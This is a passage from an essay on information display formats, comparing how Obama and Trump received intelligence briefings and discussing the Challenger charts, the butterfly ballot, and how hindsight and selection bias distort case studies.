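| Barack Obama | On a tablet, usually four articles of 1½ to 2 pages and two pages of updates | Read it |
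| Donald Trump, first term | On paper, at first usually three one-page items and brief updates | Listened to a briefer two or three times a week |
| Mike Pence, Trump's vice president | On paper, with several extra items | Read it six days a week |

Ted Gistaro, Trump's first briefer, said that Trump "doesn't really read anything", so Gistaro summarised the main points aloud, with a one-page outline and a set of graphics. Beth Sanner, who took over midway through the term, kept the outline and graphics and built what she called "story-telling" around them.

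Some signs suggest that Trump took in information this way. At the first briefing after the inauguration, Trump recalled the main points of earlier items on Libyan oil and Afghanistan, and asked for policy staff to use the Afghanistan item. But James Clapper, the outgoing director of national intelligence, remembered sessions in which an hour's discussion might contain eight or nine minutes of intelligence. Helgerson concluded that during the transition the agencies had "only limited success" in familiarising Trump with foreign developments and building a working relationship. Trump's public hostility to the agencies could explain much of that, whatever the format.

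International Business Times' *Trump Has Taken Fewer Briefings Than Biden and Obama* cites NBC News figures showing that Trump received the daily briefing 14 times in the first months after he returned to office in 2025. Over similar periods, he received it 55 times in his first term, Joe Biden 90 times and Obama 63 times. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, reportedly asked for ideas for changing the briefing. Townhall's *The Only Way We Lose This Is If We Choose to Lose* (2025) quotes NBC's report that one idea was a video version resembling a Fox News broadcast, and says that Gabbard's staff and the White House attacked the story.

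In March 2026, NBC reported that military officials were making Trump a daily video about the war with Iran. Mediaite's *Trump Gets Daily Video War Briefings of ‘Stuff Blowing Up’* reports that the video usually lasted about two minutes and showed the most successful American strikes of the previous 48 hours. Some of Trump's allies worried that he was not getting the whole picture. The Daily Beast quotes an official who told NBC that "we can't tell him every single thing that happens". Administration spokespeople disputed the criticism. Trump also got information from advisers, foreign leaders and the news.

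The worry about the video mostly concerns its content. A two-minute video could include failed strikes and damage to American allies, and a written list of successes would be just as one-sided as a video of them. The earlier changes affected content too. Obama's four articles filled six to eight pages, while Trump's main items filled three pages. Some of the missing material went into the briefer's notes, but Trump would hear it only if it came up.

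These cases show that people who brief presidents believe the format should fit the person. Gerald Ford told Helgerson that presidents' backgrounds varied so much that "there can be no one formula for future support", because some presidents knew far more about intelligence than others. That is a good reason to give them different explanations, but it doesn't settle whether they need paper, a tablet or a film.

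Comparing Obama's and Trump's results can't show whether tailoring the brief to each president helped, because the two also differed in experience, advisers, policies and trust in the agencies. Someone would have to know how well each would have done with the other's brief. There is also no agreed standard for judging most of their decisions. The number of briefings a president attends measures willingness to receive them, but people can like a format without making better decisions with it.

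The agencies could at least test understanding. For several months, a briefer could randomly assign routine items to paper or video, keeping the facts the same, and check a few days later which ones the president remembered correctly. That would show which format worked better for one reader, much as Davis and colleagues did by giving each person hundreds of trials with different charts. A president might not agree to take part, but a cabinet official or a company director might.

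### What cases add, and how they mislead

A case can reveal mistakes that are too rare to show up in an ordinary experiment. If the butterfly ballot misled 0.85% of Gore's supporters, a test with 100 of them would have a 43% chance of producing no such mistake (0.9915¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.43), and a designer could have concluded that the ballot was safe. Among hundreds of thousands of voters, the same error rate produced thousands of mistakes.

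Cases also include factors that laboratory experiments usually leave out, such as the pressure on Thiokol's managers or a president's distrust of the briefers. But one case can't show how often a format causes harm or how large the average effect is.

Hindsight makes the right display seem more obvious than it was. After the election, LePore said of the ballot, "Hindsight is 20-20, but I'll never do it again." In the Challenger case, Tufte knew that the O-rings had failed in the cold, so he knew which variable to put on each axis. The engineers suspected temperature, but other people at the meeting had to decide whether it mattered more than everything else that might affect a seal. AskTog's *Tog on Software Design* accepts that there would have been other factors to plot, but still says that Tufte's chart "would have saved the astronauts". Robison and colleagues argue that a fair judgement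 depends on what the engineers knew, or should and could have known, at the time.

Researchers can reduce this problem by showing the original charts and the improved plot to people who don't know what happened. They would also need to include launches that turned out safe, just as Elting and colleagues needed some trials that should have continued.

*Selection* is harder to deal with, because people investigate confusing displays mainly after something has gone wrong. Suppose half of all launch meetings use confusing charts, and the charts make no difference to the decision. Half of all disasters will still follow a meeting with confusing charts, and investigators of those disasters will find charts to blame. To learn whether the charts matter, investigators would also have to examine the meetings before successful launches. The charts for the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last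 have attracted far less attention.

Close results have a similar effect. In one precinct of Jasper County, South Carolina, where a voting machine had serious problems, the 2000 count gave Bush and Gore one vote each and Buchanan 239. Few people outside the state heard about it, because Bush won South Carolina by more than 220,000 votes. Wand and colleagues found it because they analysed every county they could, including the thousands where nobody had complained.
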